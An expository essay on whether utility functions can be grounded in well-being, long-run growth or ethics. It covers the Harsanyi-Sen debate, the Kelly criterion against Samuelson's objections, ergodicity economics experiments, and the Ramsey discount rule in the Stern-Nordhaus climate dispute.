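A utilitarian prefers the unequal policy, but Harsanyi's formula ranks the equal one higher. The axioms allow the square root as a utility function, and people who have it are consistent but cautious. They would take a well-being of 36 for certain over a coin toss between 100 and 0, even though the toss has an expected well-being of 50, because the toss has an expected utility of 5 and the sure thing has 6.

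Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish two objections. Sen objects that the aggregation theorem contains no independent concept of well-being, so it can't show that social welfare is the sum of people's well-being. Weymark objects that VNM utility has alternatives even as a summary of preferences. Preferences between lotteries only rank them, and if expected utility represents that ranking, so does its cube, because a larger number always has a larger cube.

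Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), explain that if welfare is measured by the cube of VNM utility, the formula for the social ranking changes from a weighted sum of utilities to a weighted sum of cube roots of welfare. Individual preferences and the ranking of policies stay the same, but the formula no longer looks utilitarian. This is compatible with the uniqueness of VNM utility up to positive affine transformation, because that result covers only functions that value a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, which the cubed function does not do.

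The economist John Roemer, in a chapter of the same book, gives an example of the opposite error. Alicia and Bogdan care only about their own welfare, which is the square root of the cash they receive. While either of them faces a lottery, their welfare is the square root of its expected payout. Roemer suggests that Alicia is usually miserable and that gambling cheers her up. An even chance of $100 or nothing gives her a welfare of about 7.1, although the average of her welfare from the two prizes is 5. Both people therefore rank lotteries by expected payout, so each person's VNM utility is the amount of cash they receive. An impartial observer who gives their VNM utilities equal weight is indifferent to how they divide $100. A utilitarian would divide it equally, for a total welfare of about 14.1, compared with 10 if one person received it all.

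In Roemer's example, VNM utility is the square of well-being, so Harsanyi's formula gives extra weight to people who are already well off. Sen's objection requires only that people may not be risk-neutral about well-being, as in the square-root example. It doesn't depend on Alicia's excitement, which one might argue belongs in a full description of the outcomes because it is something that happens to her.

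### Priority for the worse off

The square-root formula is a version of the priority view, or prioritarianism, which holds that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 36 adds 6 to the total, while raising someone from 64 to 100 adds only 2. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that any function that flattens out as well-being rises has this effect. They agree with Sen that a utilitarian needs a further premise that makes VNM utility a straight-line function of well-being. The usual candidate is Bernoulli's hypothesis, which states that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when its expected well-being is higher.

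Even without that premise, the aggregation theorem rules out some combinations of views. Suppose someone thinks people should be risk-neutral about their own well-being, but society should rank policies by the expected sum of the square roots of people's well-being. Two people face the same coin toss, which gives each of them 100 on heads and 0 on tails. The alternative is 36 each for certain. Each person's expected well-being is 50 with the toss, so the toss is better for both. But society values the toss at ½ × 20 = 10 and the certain outcome at 6 + 6 = 12, so it violates the Pareto condition by choosing the option that is worse for everyone.

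A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises must think that people should be as averse to risks to their own well-being as society is to inequality. Other prioritarians apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes, as some economists do when people disagree about probabilities.

### Does taking a risk show how much someone wants something?

Harsanyi replied that people's willingness to take risks for something shows how strongly they desire it. A patient who would accept a 30% risk of death for a cure presumably wants it more than one who would accept only 5%. He also saw no use for a second scale of welfare. If planners are going to choose policies by the sum of VNM utilities anyway, he thought, refusing to call those utilities welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation" (quoted in Greaves 2017, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*).

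This reply works only if people take different risks solely because they want things to different degrees. But the second patient might want the cure just as much as the first and also dislike gambling with anything important. The VNM method can't distinguish these two possibilities, just as it can't for the miser who dislikes gambling. Risk-taking is some evidence of how much people want things, but to treat it as a measure, Harsanyi would have to show that a separate dislike of risk either doesn't exist or is always a mistake.

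He would also need to connect desire with well-being, because people can want things that aren't good for them, as with the parent who would die to save a child. Harsanyi's filters on preferences deal with some such cases, but only by deciding which desires count towards a person's good, and choices between gambles can't determine which ones do.

Greaves suggests Harsanyi may have been an operationalist, someone who thinks a quantity has meaning only if there is a procedure for measuring it. Choices between gambles provide such a procedure for VNM utility, but Sen's independent notion of welfare seemed to have none. Sen replied with an imaginary conversation in which one speaker says his welfare numbers come from introspection, and adds that the other speaker's VNM numbers for being in different people's positions don't come from observed behaviour either.

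Greaves finds both attitudes too simple. No one can define mass by a measurement that doesn't use force or related concepts, so strict operationalism would make even physics meaningless. But confidence in introspection isn't enough to give a word meaning. For example, someone who insists on knowing whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word with no other use, hasn't asked a definite question.

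### Is the averaging form special?

Broome gives a different reason for preferring the VNM scale. If a person finds an outcome B exactly as good as a gamble with a one-third chance of a better outcome, A, and a two-thirds chance of a worse one, C, it is natural to say that the step up from B to A is twice as large as the step down from B to C.

He compares this to weighing things on a pair of scales, where two one-pound objects balance a two-pound object. We could record the square of each weight instead, and heavier objects would still have higher numbers. But then two objects marked 1 would balance one marked 4, and we sensibly prefer the simpler system of recording pounds.

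Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse also appealed to measurement theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original theory includes the mixing of lotteries as well as preferences between them. If numbers should represent both, it seems a mixture's number should be the weighted average of its parts' numbers. Only VNM utility functions have this property.

Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepted that he and Sen had overlooked this feature of the theory. But he argued that it gives no compelling ethical reason to treat the sizes of utility gaps as meaningful, and that Sen's critique also applies to the fuller description. Numbers can represent mixing in more than one way. In the square-root example, a coin toss between well-being levels of 100 and 0 is as good as a certain level of (½ × 10 + ½ × 0)² = 25. This calculation is less convenient than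 simple averaging, but it represents the same preferences and mixtures.

Charles Blackorby, David Donaldson and Weymark, in a chapter of the collection edited by Fleurbaey and colleagues, prove theorems that support weighted utilitarianism only if well-being must take the averaging form and gains are comparable between people. They see no good reason in expected utility theory to require the averaging form.

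Broome's argument succeeds only if the most natural scale is also the one that matters morally. He admits that this assumption goes beyond people's preferences and affects what we ought to do, since utilitarians maximise the total on whichever scale they adopt. He also admits that risk neutrality about well-being looks implausible at first, but that objection assumes we already know what an amount of well-being is, and he doubts that we do. If we have no earlier scale, we may construct one on which people are risk-neutral, but convenience would be a poor reason to replace a scale we already had.

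### Did well-being have a scale to begin with?

Greaves develops this doubt into a defence of Harsanyi. Suppose that movers are handling cubic packages and always agree about which of two is bigger. One of them asks whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until someone chooses a meaning for "twice as big". The doorway must be twice as wide if it means twice the length of each side, about 1.41 times as wide if it means twice the area of each face, and about 1.26 times as wide if it means twice the volume.

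Scientific terms can be indefinite in the same way. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed, and modern textbooks use "mass" for only one of them. Physicists before Einstein made some claims that are true only of rest mass and others that are true only of relativistic mass, so there may be no fact about which one they meant by "mass".

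Greaves thinks utilitarians before the 1940s were in much the same position. They could say which lives were better, but an "amount of well-being" could mean several things, one of which matched VNM utility. On her interpretation, Harsanyi chose that meaning and then showed that his premises imply a weighted form of utilitarianism. Sen and Weymark's question of whether VNM utility "really is" well-being would then have no definite answer.

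This defence works only if earlier usage left the scale open. If Bentham meant a definite quantity of pleasure with its own spacing, Harsanyi either changed the subject or has to show that the two scales agree. Ordinary usage does limit the scale somewhat. For example, nearly everyone says that $100 does more for a person when they can barely buy food than when they are comfortable. Greaves thinks VNM utility fits such judgments better than most rivals, because it derives from judgments about how much each change matters.

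She is probably right that the word was imprecise, but choosing a meaning doesn't tell the government which policy to adopt. A prioritarian could say that the equal policy produces less well-being, 72 against 100, but is better because it helps the worse off. A follower of Harsanyi could say that it produces more well-being, 12 against 10. Both choose the equal policy, and the priority view has become utilitarianism with a rescaled measure of well-being. But someone who prefers the unequal policy still has a substantive disagreement with both of them about how much inequality matters or, given Harsanyi's premises, how cautious people should be.

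### Extending a utilitarian ranking to gambles

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead accept Sen's demand for an independent concept of well-being. They assume that well-being already has a scale and that a classical utilitarian ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. They also assume that people prefer outcomes that give them more well-being, but they assume nothing about people's attitudes to risk. Their main assumption is that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and the Pareto condition.

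It follows that VNM utility must be a straight-line function of well-being. Consider two outcomes in which the first and second person have well-being levels of (a + d, b) and (a, b + d). The totals are equal, so the utilitarian ranks the outcomes equally. By the aggregation theorem, the overall ranking is also a sum of the two people's VNM utilities, u₁ and u₂, if we choose scales that include the weights. Therefore

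u₁(a + d) + u₂(b) = u₁(a) + u₂(b + d),

and so

u₁(a + d) − u₁(a) = u₂(b + d) − u₂(b).

The right-hand side doesn't contain a. A gain of d therefore adds the same amount to the first person's utility wherever that person starts, which is true only if the utility function is a straight line. The square root fails this test. A utilitarian must rank 50 and 50 equally with 100 and 0, but the square roots add up to about 14.1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

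Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises for the same people must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal. Fleurbaey and Mongin see only two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to deny that utilitarians must extend their ranking to lotteries, though Fleurbaey and Mongin think Harsanyi couldn't consistently do so. The other is to reject the VNM axioms or the Pareto condition as principles for social choices under risk.

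But whether the extension is possible depends on people's attitudes to risk. If people are cautious about well-being in the way the square root describes, no extension satisfies all the conditions, and classical utilitarianism conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. A prioritarian could also start with a ranking by the sum of square roots, assume that it can be extended to lotteries, and use the same steps to prove that VNM utility is a straight-line function of the square root of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin's theorem therefore answers the charge that Harsanyi's result has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it gives a prioritarian no reason to become a utilitarian. Greaves objects to the starting point, arguing that if "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory, the new symbols for it have no interpretation.

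In a 2025 draft, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk argue indirectly for risk neutrality. Their reasoning about exchanging Ana's and Ben's levels of well-being implies that everyone's utility depends on well-being in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risks to their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves call this incredible. But they think that if everyone must share one attitude, neutrality has the best claim because it is symmetrical between gains and losses.

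Their argument makes neutrality look less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. However, a critic may think the forced agreement is a better reason to reject one of the premises. The symmetry also depends on the right scale, because someone who is risk-neutral about well-being is risk-seeking about its square root. The argument is therefore no use to anyone who doubts that well-being has a scale of its own.

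### Measuring well-being without gambles

An independent measure of well-being could show whether VNM utility increases linearly with it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe six ways to measure well-being without using gambles, each with its own assumptions.

| Method | How it assigns numbers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Just-noticeable differences | Count the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can detect | Well-being is pleasure, and every detectable step is worth the same |
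| Physiology | Use a bodily quantity such as a hormone level or the firing rate of certain neurons | Well-being is pleasure, and equal bodily changes always matter equally |
| Time trade-off | Ask how many years in one state are as good as one year in a better state | The well-being in a life is the sum of the well-being at each time |
| Goods trade-off | Ask how much pleasure would be as good as a given outcome, with achievement held at zero | Different goods add up without affecting each other's value |
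| Person trade-off | Ask how many people would have to gain a little to match one person's larger gain | Overall goodness is the sum of well-being |
| Comparison of changes | Ask whether one exchange of outcomes is as good as another | People can compare changes directly |

The person trade-off can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that utilitarians are right to add up well-being. The time trade-off, like the QALY formula, assumes that extra years are worth no less to someone who has already lived a long time.

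Most of the preferences that a utility function has to represent come with no feeling, so intensity of feeling can't measure their strength. The philosopher R. M. Hare treated the strength of a preference as an experience. Broome replied that he prefers a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and £119,950 to £119,900, but has no time to experience these preferences. People do feel pleasure and pain, but the intensity of those feelings measures well-being only if nothing else affects how well a life goes.

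Economists have discussed just-noticeable differences since Francis Edgeworth's work in 1881. If well-being is measured by counting these differences, a person who detects finer differences in pleasure gains more well-being from the same pay rise. Greaves adds that the number of detectable steps between two states may have little to do with how much the change matters. Two improvements that seem equally important could contain very different numbers of steps.

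Comparing changes in well-being requires the weakest assumptions. Suppose death has a well-being of 0 and full health has a well-being of 1. If going from death to some state is as large an improvement as going from that state to full health, the state is at ½. Further questions can locate ¼, ¾ and so on. For the patient who refused the operation, disabled life has a VNM utility of 0.8. If this patient judges the step from death to disabled life to be as large as the step from disabled life to full health, disabled life has a well-being of 0.5, and the other 0.3 reflects caution. If the patient judges the first step to be four times as large as the second, its well-being is also 0.8. With enough answers about different states, researchers could plot VNM utility against well-being and see whether the line was straight.

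Such results would be good evidence about the people who gave them, if they didn't answer by imagining gambles. But agreement between the methods wouldn't show that the VNM axioms alone measure well-being. Weymark (2005) makes this point about another of Broome's proposals, which relies on a ranking of strengths of preference in addition to the axioms. Fleurbaey and Mongin think it begs the question to assume as an axiom that gambles and comparisons of changes agree. If the methods disagreed, Sen could conclude that VNM utility doesn't measure well-being, while Greaves could conclude that the word "well-being" covers more than one quantity. To choose between these conclusions, we would need a reason to think that comparisons of changes measure well-being better than gambles do.

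### Ranking policies without measuring well-being

In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) prove theorems that start from a single ranking of lotteries over lives rather than a scale of welfare. The ranking covers comparisons within one person's life and between people, and it determines how to compare policies that affect a fixed population. They are responding to critics who think that utilitarianism requires a precise measure of welfare, even though welfare may consist of several goods that are hard to compare.

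In the earlier example, the unequal policy is better if an even chance of the life at 100 or the life at 0 is better for a person than the life at 36 for certain. The numbers are only labels for the lives. The method doesn't require measuring how much better one life is than another, and it works even if the ranking is incomplete or violates the independence axiom.

This keeps Harsanyi's link between risk and inequality without assuming that VNM utility measures amounts of well-being. The equal policy is better than the unequal one if the certain life at 36 is better than the gamble, and worse if the gamble is better. The theorems are compatible with either judgment, so someone still has to supply the ranking of gambles.

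## Does the goal of long-run growth require logarithmic utility?

Investors who agree on almost nothing else may all want their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If any agreed goal can determine a utility function, this one should, because it concerns only amounts of money and the theorems about it are exact. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians and investors, and more recently some physicists, have argued that people with this goal should act as if the utility of wealth were its logarithm. The economist Paul Samuelson and many others have replied that no fact about growth can determine how much risk people should take.

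### A good bet that ruins almost everyone

Suppose you stake money on a fair coin, and heads multiplies your stake by 1.5 while tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so your stake grows by 5% a round on average. If you start with $100 and stake everything each time, your expected wealth is $105 after one round and $110.25 after two.

After two rounds, however, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36, and three of them leave the player with less than $100. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round. Over many rounds the proportions of heads and tails both approach one half, so nearly every player's wealth eventually shrinks at about that rate. After 100 rounds the average is $13,150 because a few players win enormous sums, but the median player has 52 cents and only 14% of players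 are ahead.

### The Kelly rule

The player can do better by holding some money back. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake in such games. Suppose the player stakes a fraction f of current wealth in every round. Heads then multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4f. If N rounds bring W heads and L tails, and wealth goes from V₀ to V, then

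V = V₀ · (1 + 0.5f)^W · (1 − 0.4f)^L.

Taking logarithms and dividing by N gives the growth rate per round:

(1/N)·log(V/V₀) = (W/N)·log(1 + 0.5f) + (L/N)·log(1 − 0.4f).

By the law of large numbers, W/N and L/N both approach ½. The growth rate therefore approaches ½log(1 + 0.5f) + ½log(1 − 0.4f), which is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth in a single round. It is highest when the product (1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f² is highest, at f = 0.25. A player who always stakes 25% of current wealth has a long-run growth rate of about 0.6% a round. At 50% the growth rate is zero, and above 50% wealth shrinks.

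The table shows what happens to $100 over 100 rounds.

| Stake in each round | Long-run growth per round | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40% | $165 | $149 | 82% |
| 25% | 0.62% | $346 | $186 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| 100% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011), give the general rule that a bettor facing two possible outcomes should risk a fraction of wealth equal to the edge divided by the odds. The edge is the average profit per dollar at risk, and the odds are the profit on a win per dollar at risk. In the coin game, each dollar staked puts 40 cents at risk to win 50 cents. The odds are therefore 1.25 and the edge is ½ × 1.25 − ½ = 0.125, so the player should risk 10% of wealth by staking 25% of it.

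### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bets are still open. Noise makes some messages wrong. If each message has a 60% chance of being right and bets pay even money, the gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run when he stakes 20% of it on every message. That growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon had defined it. This result was Kelly's main interest, but he also showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and then stay ahead.

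Kelly wrote that his use of the logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. Reinvested winnings multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the law of large numbers applies. He contrasts this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler's profits add up instead of multiplying, so he should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. With probability one, he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

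But Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, whether to stake everything depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), Breiman extended the result to strategies that change over time or react to earlier outcomes. He proved that the ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly player's converges to a finite limit whose average is at most one. If the rival's bets never come close to Kelly's, the ratio falls to zero. He also proved that, in the limit of large target fortunes, no other strategy reaches the target in fewer rounds on average.

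These theorems concern endless play or ever larger targets. For a fixed target and a fixed number of rounds, Breiman found that a different strategy has the best chance of reaching the target. Suppose one round of the coin game is left and a player with $100 needs $120. The Kelly stake can raise the total to at most $112.50, so a player with threshold utility should stake at least 40%. Someone who only wants to be ahead after 100 rounds should stake less than Kelly's 25%, as the table shows. Breiman wrote that the right bet depends on "what our goal utility is".

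### Samuelson's objection

Samuelson argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) that being almost certain to end up richer than everyone else does not make the Kelly rule nearly the best policy for everyone who plays for long enough. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), which he wrote in words of one syllable, he grants that in a long run of bets the Kelly player will almost surely "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he does not think this is a reason to change his tastes.

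In letters to the finance scholar William Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is −1/w, where w is her wealth. All three functions satisfy the condition about multiplying every prize by the same factor, so each investor stakes a fixed fraction of their wealth, however much they have and however many rounds remain. In the coin game Tom stakes 50%, Dick 25% and Harriet about 12.5%.

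Suppose Harriet starts with $100, plays 1,000 rounds and considers switching to Dick's rule. His rule has about an 80% chance of leaving her richer than her own would, and her median wealth would be about $50,000 instead of $10,500. Yet by her utility function, following Dick's rule is exactly as good as not playing. His 25% stake turns each dollar of her wealth into $1.125 or $0.90, and the average of 1/1.125 and 1/0.9 is exactly 1, so her expected utility never changes. She values following her own rule as much as a guaranteed $2,200.

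Playing more rounds doesn't give her a reason to adopt Dick's rule. The chance that it leaves her richer approaches one, but the results in the remaining cases become worse, and she gives those cases a lot of weight. Tom takes more risk than Dick. His median wealth stays at $100 however long he plays, but his rare fortunes keep growing, and he values them enough to accept that. The theorems about getting ahead concern only how often one player has more than another, while expected utility also depends on the size of the difference.

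This refutes the claim that everyone with a long enough horizon should approximately follow Kelly. It doesn't refute anything that Kelly or Breiman proved.

### Ziemba's reply

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's mathematics. He agrees that maximising the expected logarithm maximises only logarithmic utility, and says Kelly's supporters never claimed otherwise. He also agrees that a Kelly investor can lose heavily over any finite period, but argues that the strategy is very useful to people who make many favourable bets and can tolerate the losses along the way.

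His simulation illustrates both points. Investors started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each returning $1.14 per dollar on average. He ran it 1,000 times with full Kelly stakes and with half Kelly stakes.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Runs that ended above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Runs that ended at or below $1,000 | 130 | 46 |
| Worst result | $18 | $145 |

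The theorems don't show that choosing either column is a mistake. Someone who would be delighted with $100,000 and could accept losing the $1,000 may prefer the first, while someone who needs most of the money back may prefer the second.

Ziemba himself often staked much less than the full Kelly amount. For a trade on the prices of small companies' shares around New Year, the full Kelly stake was almost 75% of his wealth, but he and a colleague used a quarter of that. One reason to stake less is that investors have to estimate their odds, and overestimating them reduces growth more than underestimating them by the same amount. In the coin game, staking half the Kelly fraction keeps three quarters of the growth, while staking double keeps none. A person who cares only about growth should therefore stake less when the odds are uncertain. But Ziemba also recommends smaller stakes because they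 are safer, even though they slow growth, which reflects a preference about risk.

### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters goes further than Kelly and argues that the way wealth changes over time, rather than personal taste, determines the function a person should maximise. His argument starts from ergodicity. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel players equals its average for one player over a long time. Growth in the coin game is not ergodic, because the average over players is a gain of 5% a round, while a single player who stakes everything loses about 5% a round over a long time. Peters thinks economists are wrong to average over many sequences of events when they advise a person who will live through only one.

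Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, look for a transformation of wealth whose change in each round has the same distribution whatever happened before, so that its expected change is also its average change over time. If every bet adds or subtracts fixed sums, wealth itself has this property, and a person who wants the fastest growth should be risk-neutral. If every bet multiplies wealth, its logarithm has the property. The same person should therefore use a linear function for Kelly's dollar a week and a logarithmic one for reinvested savings. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, also reject the requirement that utility be bounded, because neither function is bounded.

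If Peters is right, the axioms leave much less freedom than they seem to. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters complains that "the arbitrariness of utility can be abused to justify reckless behaviour". His example is the square root, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli accepted as an alternative to the logarithm in the eighteenth century. Tom uses this function, and it leads him to stake so much that his wealth doesn't grow in the long run.

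The derivation shows which function someone should use if they want the fastest growth and know how their wealth changes. But Harriet can accept every step and still stake 12.5%. She also lives through only one sequence of events, and she stakes less because she worries about how it might turn out. To show that she is mistaken, Peters would need a further argument that she ought to care about her growth rate rather than her final wealth.

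The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied similarly in 2020, arguing that expected utility theory applies to single decisions and assumes nothing about averages over time, and that Peters gives long-run growth too much importance and individual preferences too little. They also objected that maximising growth can give terrible advice about a one-off choice. For instance, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a growth maximiser would rather lose 99% of their wealth for certain than take a gamble that would almost certainly double it but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it all. This breaks the continuity axiom, since no chance of ruin is small enough to accept. A defender can reply that someone who takes such a risk in every round will eventually be ruined, but that is a reason to refuse the gamble only if it will be repeated.

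Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, doubts that much in the theory is new. He finds it hard to tell which economic problem Peters is trying to solve, and reads him as recommending that people maximise the growth rate of their investments. That is Kelly's criterion, and Toda quotes Peters's remark that his "modest contribution" is to frame such observations as a question of ergodicity. On this reading, the normative part of the theory is open to Samuelson's objection. But the descriptive part makes a prediction that could have turned out false, so "pseudoscience" seems too strong a word for it.

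### The Copenhagen experiments

The prediction is that people's attitude to risk will change when the rules for gaining and losing wealth change. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that tested this with 18 people in Copenhagen. In one session, each image they saw changed their wealth by a fixed sum, and in the other, each image multiplied it by a fixed factor. After learning the effect of each image, they made more than 600 choices between gambles on the images. Their choices roughly fitted a linear utility function in the additive session and a logarithmic one in the multiplicative session.

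Doctor and colleagues objected that the sessions differed in other ways too. For example, participants couldn't see their wealth and may have been less sure of the results in one session than in the other. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found a smaller effect in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*. According to the summary in a later replication, their participants were more risk-averse under multiplicative rules only when they had to decide under time pressure.

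That replication is *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-authored. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance, showed participants their wealth throughout, and updated it immediately after every choice. They recruited 68 people and excluded 10, eight of them for failing to learn what the images did. The remaining 58 each made 160 choices between pairs of coin tosses in each session. Payment was proportional to their final points and averaged about $75.

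The researchers summarised each person's choices by a number that is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. If people have one stable function, the number should be the same in both sessions. For the whole group, the number was about 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative one (0.66 to 1.46). It was higher in the multiplicative session for all 58 people. People who were more cautious than average in one session tended to be so in the other too (correlation 0.44).

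This is strong evidence that the rules of a game affect how people gamble in it, but weaker evidence against expected utility theory, because Skjold and colleagues tested a version that applies one function to wealth after each separate choice. A participant might instead have a single utility function for the final total and take later rounds into account. Suppose someone has logarithmic utility for the total, holds 1,000 points, and can accept or refuse a coin toss that adds 309.5 points or takes away 241.5. If this is the last round, they should refuse. If they expect another 5,000 points from later rounds, the toss is small compared with the total, so they should accept. In the multiplicative game, later rounds multiply both results by the same factor, so looking ahead makes no difference. A participant with one stable logarithmic function can therefore seem to have nearly linear utility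 in the first session and logarithmic utility in the second.

The experiment also can't show that the participants chose well. Payment was proportional to final points, so, ignoring the upper limit on payments, anyone who wanted the highest expected payment should have been risk-neutral in both sessions. In the multiplicative session, participants gave up some expected money for a higher typical payment. Some economists would call that excessive caution for sums this small, while Peters would call it optimal. They disagree about what the participants should have been trying to achieve, so observing more choices won't settle the matter.

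### What a person accepts in accepting the goal

The goal also needs to be more exact than "the highest long-run growth rate". Finkelstein and Whitley (1981) point out in *Optimal strategies for repeated games* that very different strategies can share the same rate. A player who stakes everything for the first 1,000 rounds of the coin game, and 25% after that, has the same long-run growth rate as someone who stakes 25% from the start. Yet after those 1,000 rounds, the first player's median wealth is around 10⁻²³ of their starting wealth. An investor who thinks this matters cares about more than the long-run growth rate.

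The utility function also depends on how growth is defined, so two investors who both want the fastest growth could use different ones. Cherubini (2025), in *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk*, models markets in which trading time runs at a random speed, and he averages growth over the possible speeds. Under one common assumption about the speed, this means maximising the expected value of a power function like Harriet's. For an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 6% of wealth, but his formula gives about 4% when the speed is moderately variable.

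The economist Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, pointed out that for simple repeated bets like the coin game, the dispute depends on what people's utility is a function of. If it is a fixed function of final wealth, Samuelson is right, and the Kelly rule may never come close to the best policy for them. If it is a fixed function of the growth rate they achieve, the Kelly rule is best in the long run for cautious and bold people alike, because the growth rate from any fixed stake becomes almost certain as the rounds go on, and everyone prefers a higher rate to a lower one.

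So in the limit, the goal selects a strategy whatever people's attitudes to risk. But real investors stop after some number of rounds, and until then their growth rate is uncertain. If they value that rate in proportion to its size, then for a fixed number of rounds their utility is logarithmic in final wealth. They must then regard falling from $2,000 to $1,000 as just as bad as falling from $2 million to $1 million. Harriet thinks the first loss is a thousand times worse. To accept the goal, she would have to give up that view, which is the source of her caution.

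Engineers face the same choice when they design software that learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) report that a standard learning method loses money in the coin game, while methods that aim for growth can learn to win. They recommend the growth methods provided we care how a single agent performs over a long period. One of these methods maximises a weighted average of expected reward and long-run growth. The designer chooses the weight, and nothing in the coin game determines what it should be.

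The fund managers of a university that expects to last for centuries may have good reason to choose long-run growth as their goal. If they choose it, they can call a 60% stake in the coin game a mistake. A retired couple who will live on their savings next year may have better reason to stake 10%, or nothing. They understand the mathematics of growth as well as the fund managers do, but they need the money sooner.

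## Can ethics set the numbers in public policy?

Officials deciding whether to build a flood barrier can't just follow their own preferences about risk, as a retired couple can with their savings, because they spend other people's money and many of those who will benefit haven't been born. They need one utility function for everyone, and they have to defend it to people who would have chosen a different one.

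### One number for the value of money

Most economists who advise governments use a power function or the logarithm, the family that follows from the condition about multiplying every prize. If a person consumes c dollars' worth of goods and services a year, an extra dollar is worth

c^(−η)

to them. The number η (the Greek letter eta) sets how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar for someone with a tenth of another person's income counts 10^η times as much, which is 10 times as much if η is 1 and 100 times if η is 2. If η is 0, it counts the same whoever gets it.

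The value of η matters whenever a policy moves money between people. Suppose a programme taxes the richer of these two people to help the poorer one, but some of the money is lost. The programme is worth running if more than 10 cents of each dollar arrives when η = 1, or more than 1 cent when η = 2.

### The Ramsey rule

The same number affects how much governments should spend on the future. Frank Ramsey, who anticipated von Neumann and Morgenstern's use of gambles, also published a theory in 1928 of how much a nation should save. Economists take from it a rule for the discount rate, the annual rate at which a future dollar loses value compared with a dollar today:

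discount rate = δ + η × g.

Here g is the annual growth of consumption per person. If people are 2% richer next year, an extra dollar will be worth about 2η% less to them. The other term, δ, is "pure time preference", the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. Ramsey thought δ should be zero and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and a policy would prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years. The table shows what preventing that damage is worth today, with continuous compounding.

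| Pure time preference | η | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $122,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | $30,200 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 4.1% | $16,600 |
| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4,100 |

A policy costing $50,000 today passes in the first row and fails in all the others. People in 100 years are about 7.4 times richer in every row, so the results differ only because of value judgments. Raising pure time preference to 1.5% or doubling η is enough on its own to reject the policy, though doubling η reduces the present value of its benefits more.

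### Stern and Nordhaus

The first row uses the values of δ and η in the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. (Stern assumed slower growth, so his discount rate was about 1.4%.) The last row uses the values that the economist William Nordhaus put into his climate model, DICE, in 2007. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions at once, while Nordhaus recommended modest cuts that would deepen over time. When Nordhaus tried Stern's values in DICE, the resulting carbon price was roughly ten times as high.

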